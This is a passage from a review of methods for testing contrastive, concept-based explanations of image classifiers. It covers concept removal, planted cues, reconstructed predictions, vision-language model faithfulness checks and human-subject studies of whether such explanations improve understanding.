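The goat sentence implies predictions that anyone with access to the model can test. If the classifier favoured goat over sheep mainly because it detected no wool, adding wool should lower the margin sharply, and adding grass should hardly change it. This kind of check is a sensible first step because it needs only the existing model and a few pictures, and an explanation that fails it isn't worth testing further.

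### Removing the cited concepts

The tester writes down which way the margin should move when a concept is removed, then removes the concept and measures the margin again. Visser and colleagues did this in two ways for their contrastive scores. In the simpler one, they set a concept's amount to zero and rebuilt the activations from the remaining concepts. This checks the arithmetic but can't expose a wrong explanation, because the rebuilt margin has to fall by exactly the concept's score when only a linear step follows the layer they used and their baseline contains no concepts.

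The other way changes the picture's real activations $a$. If $\hat{w}$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

$$a' = a - \langle a, \hat{w} \rangle\, \hat{w},$$

where $\langle a, \hat{w} \rangle$ measures how far the activations extend in the concept's direction. Here the result could contradict the scores, because the real activations contain things that the ten concepts miss. For beagles and English foxhounds, the margin moved in the directions that the signs of the scores predicted. Ordinary importance for "beagle" did not produce this pattern.

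Visser and colleagues then removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 ImageNet class pairs. They measured how much further this moved the margin in the predicted direction than removing two other concepts did. The contrastive ranking beat a random choice of concepts. It also beat ranking by ordinary importance, but mainly for concepts that favour the alternative class.

This is roughly what one would expect, because ordinary importance scores for "beagle" already identify concepts that raise the beagle logit, and removing those usually lowers the margin too. But they can't identify a concept in beagle pictures that favours foxhound. Contrastive scores therefore seem most useful when an explanation has to include evidence against the label.

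A tester can't check "has no wool" by deletion, because there is no wool to delete, so they have to add some. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* includes a test of this kind. Three of the four concepts that separated malamutes from huskies showed grass, so Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted a patch of grass into the corner of 128 pictures that the model had labelled "husky". They also tried crops that represented the other malamute concepts, and a black patch to see how much of the effect came from covering part of the picture.

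| Patch | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Black | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Malamute concept showing a tail | 0.162 | 0.155 |
| Malamute concept showing a head | 0.444 | 0.325 |

The grass raised the malamute probability and the black patch did not, so the grass itself had an effect. That effect was not large enough to put malamute ahead of husky on average. The head's effect is harder to interpret because it widened husky's lead from 0.085 to 0.119 but also raised the ratio of malamute to husky from 0.48 to 0.73. A head probably takes probability away from every class that isn't a dog, which raises both breeds. Reporting the margin for each picture would have avoided this problem.

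The size of a change also matters, because a label that changes only when the activations are moved very far is weak evidence about the original picture. In another test, Herdt and Otero Baguer moved the activations of one class towards another, at right angles to the boundary between them. They tried ten distances and reported the most successful one. The average probability of the target class rose from almost 0 to 0.995 at the last convolutional layer, but reached only 0.375 at the end of the previous stage of the network. Only averaging and a linear step follow the last convolutional layer, so moving the activations further in the right direction there keeps raising the probability of the target class.

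### Why removing one concept disturbs others

Concept vectors come from example pictures, and concepts that often occur together in those pictures can have similar vectors. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of beards and neckties in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where both are common in pictures of men.

Suppose a beard moves the activations by (1, 0) and a necktie moves them by (0, 1). If 50% of the bearded people in the examples wear neckties and only 10% of the people without beards do, the average difference between the two groups is (1, 0.4). If an analyst uses this difference as the "beard" vector and subtracts it from the activations for a picture of a bearded man with a necktie, (1, 1), the result is (0, 0.6). The subtraction removes the beard and also 40% of the necktie, so if the label changes, the necktie may be the reason.

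*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* adjusts the concept vectors with a penalty that pushes them towards right angles to one another while keeping each pointed at its own concept. Removing a concept with the adjusted vectors disturbed correlated concepts less than removing it with ordinary vectors. But a network may represent two concepts in overlapping directions, and forcing their vectors to right angles would then misrepresent at least one of them.

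Canizales and colleagues accept that erasing a concept can also change concepts that should stay the same. A tester can look for such side effects by measuring all the concept scores before and after each removal. The tester can also remove a few concepts that the explanation doesn't cite. If removing them changes the margin just as much, the explanation has not identified which concepts mattered.

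### Planting a cause

An explanation of an ordinary network is hard to check because nobody knows the correct one. A tester who plants a false cue in the training data has a known answer to compare it with. Abid and colleagues did this in 20 scenarios to test their conceptual counterfactual explanations. In each, they trained a network to recognise five animals from 750 pictures, with one animal appearing only alongside a particular cue, such as dogs only in snow. They then took 50 misclassified pictures of that animal without the cue and checked whether the cue was among the three highest-ranked concepts.

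On average, it was for 95% of the pictures. The figure was at least 90% in 17 of the scenarios and lowest for dogs on grass (70%) and dogs on sand (76%). For a control model trained without a planted cue, the paper gives an average of 4%, although its figures for the individual scenarios average 7%. Most of the control model's hits came from naming water for birds and horses for dogs. These may not all be false alarms, since a network can learn such associations from ordinary photographs.

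Testing each concept separately did nearly as well as searching over all of them together, reaching 91%. Most of the difference came from one scenario, dogs with chairs, where the joint search found the cue for 98% of the pictures and the separate tests found it for 36%. Abid and colleagues had to write their own version of CoCoX, the method that searches for fault-lines, because the published code lacked the algorithm, and they changed several parts. Their version reached 73%, but this is only a rough comparison.

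A high score can be misleading when the model hardly uses the planted cue. In one scenario, all the training pictures of elephants included a building. The model recognised 82% of elephants with a building and 72% of those without, a difference of five pictures in 50. Yet the method named buildings for every mistake it explained. The model would probably have misclassified some of those elephants even with a building present. The method looks for concepts that would correct the label if added, but the absence of such a concept isn't always what caused the error.

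Abid and colleagues also made the test harder. When only some of an animal's training pictures contained the cue, the method still found it in most scenarios as long as about 20% or more did. They then removed the planted concept from the vocabulary. For dogs in snow, the top concepts became mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. For bears with chairs, they were food, candlestick, plate, lamp and fabric. Abid and colleagues suggest that a developer might guess the missing cue from such a list. But it would still be wrong to tell a reader that the picture wasn't labelled "dog" because it has no mountain.

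The opposite test adds to the test pictures a cue that the model never saw in training, so a good method should assign it no importance. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, inserted a microscope-lens artefact into photographs of skin lesions and examined a skin-cancer classifier trained without it. Across nine test collections, the correlation between the artefact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, linear detectors assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance. Scores based on concept vectors also stayed high.

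These scores are wrong because the artefact is correlated with melanoma. When most of the melanomas in a test collection have the artefact, anything the network computes about melanoma also helps to predict the artefact. An artefact detector trained on such a collection may therefore mostly detect melanoma.

ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class. When several concepts could explain the same variation, it assigns that variation to the strongest. It attributed less than 1% to the microscope artefact in the last two layers of the clean model. In models that Rane and colleagues had trained to rely on the artefact, its share of the importance at the output was as high as 43%. ICON also reports how much variation none of the listed concepts explains, which can indicate that the vocabulary is incomplete.

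If a network really uses two correlated concepts, the rule for sharing credit may give the weaker one too little. ICON also doesn't measure the margin between two classes, so it seems more useful for checking a vocabulary than a finished sentence contrasting goats and sheep.

### Rebuilding the prediction

If a few concepts are enough to produce a label, a picture made from only those concepts should get the same label. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested this by extracting four concepts for each class and finding the crop from the training pictures that best matched each one. They stacked the four crops into a single picture and ran the model on it. With a ResNet-50, the new picture got the intended label for 99.6% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

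That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model might already have given some of the individual crops that label. In a stricter version, Herdt and Otero Baguer used a crop only if the model gave both the crop and its source picture a different label. This still worked for 911 of the 1,000 classes. For "basketball", the model labelled the four crops "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar", but gave the stacked picture a basketball probability of 0.96. Two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on a sports-hall floor, were enough for a probability of 0.87, although neither shows that the game is basketball.

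This works partly because the network's logits for the stacked picture are roughly the average of its logits for the crops, apart from effects at the edges. Suppose one crop scores 10 for volleyball, 8 for basketball and 2 for horizontal bar, and another scores 2, 8 and 10. The averages are 6, 8 and 6, so basketball scores highest although neither crop got that label. The test therefore shows that the crops contain evidence for the class, but not that this evidence is what a person would name, because a crop chosen for its jersey also contains an arm, some background and various colours.

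A failed test can also be useful, as it was for malamutes. In the June 2025 version of the paper, choosing concepts that separated malamutes from huskies raised the malamute score from 0.26 to 0.81. Herdt and Otero Baguer advise discarding the explanation for any class that fails, which seems right. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it shows that the concepts can produce the label but not that the model needed them to classify the original photograph.

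### Noise, rotation and length

An explanation should not change much when the picture changes in ways that make no difference to the model. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* tests this on 615 pictures of teapots and 328 of vases by adding noise to each or rotating it by 10° or 180°. It measures stability by the number of concepts in the explanation.

Even the original explanations were long. The paper divides the concepts into four ranges, each accounting for a quarter of the total relevance to the label. The median explanation had about 17 concepts in the most relevant range, 40 in the second, 78 in the third and about 100 in the least relevant. Restricting an explanation to the most important concepts shortens it considerably, but still leaves more than the two or three that a goat sentence needs. The network seems to use evidence from many filters,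 so whoever writes the sentence still has to leave out most of the concepts.

Turning the pictures upside down had no significant effect on length except in the least relevant range. A turn of only 10° had significant effects in three of the four ranges, according to the paper's table, though the text calls the change in the most relevant range not significant. The paper suggests that some important parts, such as a vertical handle, look much the same upside down. Another possible explanation is that a 10° turn slightly blurs the pixels and leaves empty corners, while a 180° turn does neither.

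Noise changed the length of the explanations significantly in every range, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The results section reports shorter explanations and describes the plots as shifting downwards, whereas the discussion reports longer ones. Shorter seems more likely, given the description of the plots.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of these effects. If the tests used all 943 pictures, the average change in the most relevant range was about 0.84 standard deviations for noise, but only 0.18 for the 10° turn. With so many pictures, even a change too small for a reader to notice can be significant.

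Noise can replace all 17 concepts in an explanation with 17 others without changing its length, a limitation that the paper acknowledges. A better measure is the number of concepts shared by the explanations before and after noise is added, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, "horns, beard, no wool" and "horns, no wool" share two of three concepts, so their overlap is 0.67. The tester should also record the margin, because a faithful explanation ought to change if noise greatly changes the evidence the model uses.

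### How many explanations one picture has

Two explanations with no overlap can both be correct, because one picture can have many minimal change sets and many sufficient sets. Canizales and colleagues counted the sets they found for four groups of pictures. These are the average counts per picture from their follow-up search, which uses their own method of erasing concepts and reuses sets found for other pictures in the same group.

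| Group of pictures | Sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, labelled correctly | 548 | 1,602 |
| Trucks, labelled as something else | 88 | 46 |
| Cats, labelled correctly | 714 | 337 |
| Satellite pictures of lakes, labelled "pasture" | 10,234 | 665 |

For the cars, the average number of change sets found ranged from 3 to 1,602, depending on the combination of search and erasure methods. The searches stopped early, so a picture may have many more valid sets than any of them found.

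A few explanations nevertheless apply to most pictures. In each of the four groups, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer sets to cover every picture, and the next best method usually needed no more than ten. Canizales and colleagues also split each group in half and found that the five most common explanations in each half largely agreed in most cases. When they mixed the groups, each explanation covered a smaller share of the pictures, which suggests that the common ones were specific to their groups.

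An explanation can apply to many pictures without making sense. For satellite pictures of annual crops, the five most widely applicable explanations included the single concepts "fairy" and "coal". One of the top explanations for ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The same odd concept can appear in the explanations for hundreds of pictures if its vector resembles a pattern that the network uses.

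The sufficient sets also rely on monotonicity, the assumption that once the label has returned to the original, restoring more erased concepts never changes it. When Canizales and colleagues restored up to ten random concepts, the label stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the group. They also tested the other direction. When they erased up to ten more concepts after a change set had changed the label, it remained different from the original in 72.0% to 93.9% of checks. The assumption is a fair approximation for some groups and a poor one for others. In the worst group, it would be unsafe to tell a reader that the cited concepts are enough regardless of which others are present.

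Showing only one of the many valid sets requires a reason. The strongest reason applies when changing a single concept is enough to change the class. Every sufficient set must then contain that concept, because it shares at least one concept with every change set. In the small made-up classifier, adding wool is enough to turn the goat into a sheep, so both sufficient sets include the absence of wool. The absence of wool is not a complete explanation by itself. A sufficient set can leave out the horns if it includes the beard.

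If no single concept is enough, which set of concepts to report depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to trust the model on thousands of pictures probably needs the set that covers the most of them, while a rare set may be more informative about one strange mistake. The program should state how it chose the set and introduce it with "one set of changes that would be enough is", since "because" alone suggests that there is only one answer.

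### Reasons that multimodal models give

A multimodal model, which accepts images and produces text, can answer "why goat rather than sheep?" directly. Its answer may look like the goat sentence, but the model writes it without anyone measuring a margin or searching for a change set. A separate check is therefore needed to tell whether the stated reasons match what the model used.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) describes an automatic way to test whether a vision-language model's explanation is faithful. A language model lists the visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor alters them. The vision-language model then answers again, and a language model checks whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture. Llama 3.2 Vision, a fairly small model from 2024, had an average consistency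 score of 0.435, with a reported uncertainty of 0.116. Scores varied considerably between models, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

The scores also depend on the tools. If the editor removes the horns but also changes the shape of the head, a change in the classifier's answer may be unrelated to the horns. The paper compares different editors and judges, and recommends the more capable language model because the altered pictures depend on the quality of the feature list and the editing instructions.

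*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses similar edits and gives the judge detailed scoring rules. The model gets the top score of 5 if its answer changes correctly and its explanation reflects the edit. It can also get a 5 if its answer stays the same but its explanation stops citing the removed feature and relies on those that remain. A correct answer with a weak explanation gets a 3.

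The rule for unchanged answers is reasonable, because a goat without horns is still a goat, but it lets a model pass even if it used none of the features its explanation cites. Suppose the model identifies the goat only from the rocky hillside, but its explanation cites the horns and beard. After the editor removes the horns, the answer is still "goat" and the explanation cites only the beard. The model gets full marks, although neither feature affected its answer. A stricter test would remove all the cited features together and, separately, replace the hillside. If only the new background changes the answer to "sheep", the explanation did not cite what the model used.

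## Testing whether people understand the model better

An explanation can pass every check against the model and still not improve people's understanding of it. To test this, an experimenter has to give people a task, and the choice of task strongly affects the result.

In forward simulation, participants study examples with explanations, then predict the classifier's labels for new pictures. The new pictures must appear without the goat sentence, because it contains the label. They must also include some that the classifier gets wrong, because someone who has learned nothing about the classifier can still answer "goat" for a picture of a goat and match its label whenever the classifier is correct.

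Other studies ask participants which features the model relies on, such as the horns or the hillside, and compare their answers with what the experimenter knows about the model. Some ask whether a particular prediction is right. Users often need to know this, but someone who is good at recognising goats can answer from the picture alone. Preference and satisfaction ratings are the easiest to collect, but they measure people's opinions of an explanation rather than their knowledge of the model.

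### Doing well on one measure and badly on another

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took several of these measures from the same 200 people. Participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of each curve was random, with peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to know where to look. They predicted the classes of 20 curves with feedback, then 20 more without it. The heatmap could stay on the screen throughout because it showed which stretch mattered but not the curve's class.

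Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the last 20 labels. Only 12 of those 23 could say that the AI used peaks and valleys. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. The shapes were abstract, so some of these 11 people may have known more than they could put into words. A researcher who asked only for the rule would have counted about half of the good predictors as failures.

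Ratings were a worse guide to how well people understood the model. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were right only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over all the groups, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with the accuracy of people's predictions.

HIVE, a protocol that Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. In its agreement task, participants see a prediction and its explanation and say how confident they are that the prediction is correct. In its distinction task, they see explanations for four possible classes of the same picture and choose the correct class, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues tested four methods on nearly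 1,000 people. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and were too similar for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

None of the four methods produced sentences about named concepts, so these results aren't direct evidence against the goat sentence. The distinction task would still be a good way to test it. A program can usually write "sheep rather than goat, because..." for the same picture, and if readers find that sentence just as convincing, the explanation won't help them notice mistakes.

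### The best result for fault-lines

The most favourable evidence for this form of explanation as a whole comes from the *CX-ToM* experiments by Akula and colleagues. They recruited 150 people with no background in computer vision from a university's psychology subject pool, and 60 people with experience training image classifiers. Each participant saw 25 pictures with the classifier's labels and one type of explanation, then eight test pictures without labels or explanations. Most groups had 12 non-experts or five experts. The table gives the main scores.

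| Explanation | Contrastive | Uses concepts | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | – | – | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | No | No | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LIME heatmap | No | No | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Concept vectors | No | Yes | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Pertinent positives and negatives | Yes | No | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* | Yes | No | 50.9% | 64.5% |
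| Fault-lines, pair of classes chosen at random | Yes | Yes | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines, pair chosen for the user | Yes | Yes | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Taken at face value, the non-experts' scores suggest that contrast and concepts work best together. Non-experts scored about 50% with explanations that used only concepts or only contrast, and almost 20 points more with fault-lines, which use both. Choosing the pair of classes to suit the user added only three points.

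However, fault-lines differ from the other methods in more than these two respects. They mention only a few concepts, and Akula and colleagues had removed the noisy ones by hand. No group saw an equally short list of concepts without a comparison, or a comparison with graded concepts. The experiment therefore can't show whether the advantage came from the comparison, the concepts, the brevity or the removal of noisy concepts.

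The groups were also small. Scores among Baer and colleagues' participants with correct heatmaps had a standard deviation of 23.7 points. With that much variation, a comparison of two groups of 12 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 27 points.

Akula and colleagues report far less variation, which is hard to reconcile with the design. With eight questions, each person's score must be a multiple of 12.5%. A group that averages 72.1% must therefore have a standard deviation of at least five points, but the paper's table gives 1.1. That is too small even for a standard error, which would be at least 1.5. They must have calculated either the scores or the variation in some other way.

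It is also unclear what the score measures. Akula and colleagues call it "justified trust" and define it by whether people can tell which pictures the classifier will get right and wrong. But in the test they describe, people name the class. They report that random guessing would score 6.6%, about one in 15, which fits naming a class but not choosing between right and wrong. Anyone who named the animal in the picture would have matched the classifier whenever it was correct, so a score of 21% without explanations suggests that the classifier got most of the test pictures wrong, or that the options were hard to tell apart.

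Non-experts rated the fault-lines chosen for them at 7.7 out of 9 for understandability, compared with 3.6 for concept vectors. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took to answer the test questions. Akula and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other networks, and fault-lines again did better. On ResNet-50, non-experts scored 54.2% with randomly chosen fault-lines and 42.2% with concept vectors. Each group in these repeat comparisons had only four non-experts or two experts.

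### Contrast between heatmaps

Xie and colleagues came closer to testing contrast by itself, because all their participants saw heatmaps. They tested 60 postgraduates on a machine learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates with no experience of training such models, with each set split into three groups of 20. Each participant saw a picture, two labels that were hard for the classifier to separate, and a heatmap for each label. They then had to match the heatmaps to the labels.

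With ordinary heatmaps, the postgraduates were right 45% of the time and the undergraduates 40%, which is slightly worse than guessing. With heatmaps from *SCOUT*, which contrast each class with all the other top classes, the figures were 57% and 51%. With CWOX, which contrasts classes that compete for the same object, they rose to 83% and 75%. Which classes were contrasted therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the heatmaps contrasted classes at all.

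Xie and colleagues describe the task as forward simulation, although participants didn't have to predict a label. For one picture, the CWOX heatmap for "ambulance" highlighted a red cross and the one for "police van" didn't. A participant could match these heatmaps to their labels just by knowing what ambulances look like. The task usefully shows that contrastive heatmaps are easier to tell apart, but participants could have scored just as well with heatmaps that merely agreed with common sense.

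Contrastive explanations have also done better in studies of other AI systems. In a 2024 experiment with 628 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary justifications of an AI's choice with explanations of how that choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. The contrastive explanations did more to improve people's later decisions without the AI, and did not make their decisions with it less accurate. This is good evidence that a comparison can help people learn, provided it addresses the mistake they are likely to make. But the experiment tested people's skill at the task, not their knowledge of the model. A contrastive explanation could teach someone to tell goats from sheep without showing them that the classifier relies on the hillside.

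### Preferred, but no more useful

Bird watchers are a suitable audience for contrastive explanations because their field guides also explain how to tell similar species apart. In *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani analysed answers from 19 bird watchers with a median of 13 years' experience. The participants saw 24 photographs from five pairs of easily confused species, such as the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye. They saw each photograph once with a standard heatmap and once with a contrastive one, which the researchers made by subtracting the heatmap for the similar species.

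On a seven-point scale, the median rating for highlighting the right areas was 4.5 for the standard heatmaps and 5 for the contrastive ones. The median rating for whether people would recommend the heatmap was 4 for the standard ones and 5 for the contrastive ones. Both differences were statistically significant. The bird watchers identified 86.0% of the birds correctly with contrastive heatmaps and 84.9% with standard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

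These participants could already identify most of the birds and could always see the photograph without its heatmap, so they had little room to improve. The task also didn't test what they knew about the classifier. The result shows that preference can change without a visible gain in performance, but it doesn't rule out a gain for beginners.

The preference may not be specific to contrast either. In an experiment with 26 other bird watchers, Soltani and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of 11 networks without contrasting any species. The median ratings rose from 4 to 5.5 and from 3 to 5, more than they rose with contrast. Perhaps bird watchers like any change that brings a heatmap closer to what their field guides show.

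The results of a much larger study of preferences counted against contrastive explanations. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 698 people rank six ways of explaining an AI's decision. Each participant read about one situation, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. The "complete" explanation listed every factor. Three contrastive explanations gave only the decisive factors, comparing the person with someone who had the opposite outcome, with their own past, or with a hypothetical version of themselves. The last two described a similar case with the same outcome.

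Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest for trust, usefulness, understandability and sufficient detail. For a refused loan, however, they preferred the comparison with a successful applicant and the statement of what would have changed the decision. For a driver warned of a delay, they rated a comparison with an ordinary day about as highly as the complete explanation.

In the rankings, people found it easier to pick out the important information in most of the shorter explanations than in the complete one, but felt that the complete one helped them understand the decision better. Supporters of short contrastive explanations usually assume that making the important information easier to pick out also helps people understand the decision.

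Ahn and colleagues didn't test whether participants could predict a decision, so those who felt they understood may have been wrong. All three contrastive explanations were also short and the complete one was long, so length varied along with contrast. A refused loan concerns the reader personally, and some participants disliked any comparison with other people. This is unlikely to bother someone reading about a goat and a sheep.

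A gap between opinion and performance also appeared with the counterfactual explanations in Warren, Byrne and Keane's drink-driving study.

### Concepts without names

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) held that an explanation should at least work better than looking at pictures and the model's output. They invented two block-built animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. They trained a network on pictures in which colour and the shape of the blocks were also linked to the class. Because they could change one attribute at a time, they could measure how much each one affected the network's label. Changing the legs altered the label in 41.7% of cases, for instance, and changing the colour did so in 7.1%.

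The main study had 240 participants, 192 of whom gave usable answers. They judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would be right half the time. One group saw 50 plain pictures, arranged by how strongly the network classified the animal as a Peeky or a Stretchy. Another saw counterfactuals, which were rows of pictures in which a Peeky gradually turned into a Stretchy. The third saw concepts that matrix factorisation had found in the network, each shown as a row of five pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

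| Explanation | All attributes | Legs (relevant) | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The people who saw concepts did considerably worse than chance. Four-fifths of them thought the background mattered, although it didn't. Many had expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every picture. The whole animal was often highlighted, so they couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or posture was responsible.

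This is strong evidence against showing people unnamed concepts as coloured regions, but much weaker evidence against explanations that name a concept in words, such as "blue". The correlation between these concepts and the network's output was only 0.21 to 0.34, so poor concepts may have done as much harm as poor presentation. Still, the plain pictures were a hard baseline to beat, as the example pictures were in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of named concepts.

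The counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but the background also changed slightly along each row, and 12 people took this to mean the background was relevant. Overall, counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the plain pictures. Contrast can't explain the difference between the groups, because with only two classes, every explanation of why the answer was "Peeky" also explains why it wasn't "Stretchy", and the plain pictures showed both animals side by side.

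In their written answers, some participants reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in blue. Most people who looked for such a strict rule missed the role of colour. Others noticed that Peekies were only more likely to be blue, and this helped them. A yes-or-no explanation such as "Peeky, because it is blue" could encourage people to look for a strict rule, and they might then reject a true explanation when they first see a blue Stretchy.

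Sixt and colleagues also explain why they didn't ask whether the network was fit for use. In their pilot studies, people approved models that they knew to be biased.

### When the comparison is extra work

A contrastive explanation can be shorter only if the reader already knows the alternative, and keeping it in mind takes effort. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested whether the shorter explanation is worth that effort. Their experiment varied contrast and length separately, which the image studies did not, but it used maze-navigating computer agents rather than an image classifier.

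Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moves. She goes up in the lower half of the maze, down in the upper half, and stays still if her way is blocked. They then used a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, to predict a different agent's next move. Every branch of a complete tree ended in a move, while some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice". Both kinds of tree had a small version with four or five endings and a large version with nine or ten, and the study included all four combinations of sizes.

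The contrastive tree never had a significant advantage over the complete one, even when it was smaller. When both trees were large, people answered faster with the complete one. When both were small, speed didn't differ significantly, but people found the complete tree easier. People were also faster with the complete tree, and found it easier, when it was the smaller of the two. When the contrastive tree was smaller, the two performed about equally. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any comparison.

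Memory doesn't seem to have been the problem, since 98% of participants could still apply Alice's rule when tested halfway through. They may have needed time to work out her move. Nearly everyone knows what a sheep looks like, so the goat sentence should take readers less time to understand. It would take longer with an unfamiliar alternative, such as a thylacine. The study also excluded 36 of 87 people for failing the practice questions, so it may not represent readers who find such charts difficult.

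The contrastive trees also differed from the goat sentence because they gave no reasons. They only showed what the agent would do, leaving out whatever it had in common with Alice. Still, the result undermines the argument that a comparison must be easier to understand because it contains less.

Narayanan and colleagues mention one study, by Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir, in which contrast did help. People were more successful at picking the better of two agents when they saw a summary of where the agents disagreed than when they saw two complete summaries. Participants in that study had to compare the agents to do the task, whereas in the maze comparison was an extra step.

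An older experiment compared the two halves of a contrastive question. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people how a context-aware system behaved, then tested their understanding of it. Explanations of why the system had done something gave people a better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately. This agrees with the research showing that people find absent features harder to use. The result may not apply to the goat sentence, which gives both kinds of reason at once.

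Another question is whether people explain by contrast. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) had people read 100 short biographies of medical workers and mark the words that showed each person's profession. Some answered "why is this person a surgeon?" and others "why a surgeon rather than a physician?" People marked an average of four words for the contrastive question, compared with eight for the other. But they agreed about as well across the two groups as within them. Explanations computed from language models also matched the human answers equally well with and without contrast. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain by contrast.

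The shorter answers support part of the case for contrast, since the question made people more selective. Marking words also can't capture an absence. Someone who thought "a surgeon, because nothing here mentions teeth" would have had nothing to mark. Eberle and colleagues studied how people explain a label, not how well they understand a model. On understanding, they cite Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig, who had people predict a language model's behaviour and found contrastive explanations more intuitive.

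### How much accuracy readers need

Any of these explanations may be partly wrong about the model, and users normally can't tell. Baer and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were by shifting the heatmap so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the stretch that decided the label. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Labels predicted correctly | People who stated the rule |
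|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Most of the benefit was gone at 70% overlap, and a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a small gain.

The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, one group predicted very well and another stayed near chance. In the two conditions with the least accurate heatmaps, nobody scored above 75%. Errors in the explanation therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

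This gives a reason to check explanations against the model before testing them on people. Otherwise, a study may find no benefit from contrast only because its explanations were inaccurate. The percentages don't carry over to sentences, though, because a heatmap that is 70% correct still covers most of the right area, while a sentence about a goat with one false statement out of three may point the reader to a feature the model never used. Accuracy also isn't enough, since even perfect heatmaps left about half of the participants near chance.

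### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) did this for concept explanations of text classifiers. A language model gets a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It may also get example texts with the classifier's labels and the concepts behind each label. It then predicts the classifier's labels for new texts that come without explanations. With GPT-4o-mini as the participant, the researchers ran 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, explanation method and other settings for about $7.

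The low cost makes it possible to compare far more methods than any human study could. Different language models ranked the methods consistently, and a form of matrix factorisation performed best overall. Poché and colleagues say that language models are not a substitute for human studies, and offer the results as an approximation for deciding which human studies are worth paying for.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and several new ones, found that the approximation can fail because the explanations barely change the language models' answers. The study largely reproduced the earlier ranking. But on several datasets, a language model given only the task and the class names already predicted more than 70% of the classifier's labels. On a set of film reviews, the language models' answers matched the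 true labels almost every time, whatever explanation they were given.

The classifier had labeled half of the test texts correctly and half incorrectly, so always giving the true label would score 50%. To reach 70%, a language model must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It may do so because the same texts are hard for both models, without having learned anything about the classifier.

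Clearly different explanations could lead to the same score. Two methods both scored 71.2% on one group of medical professions, although one described its concept for dentists with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Telling the language model explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores.

To guard against this shortcut, *ConSim* had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 0". The follow-up shows that this creates another shortcut. It added a deliberately useless method whose concepts were just the class names, so an explanation for Class 0 might cite the concept "surgeon". This method beat all the others because it revealed what the hidden labels stood for.

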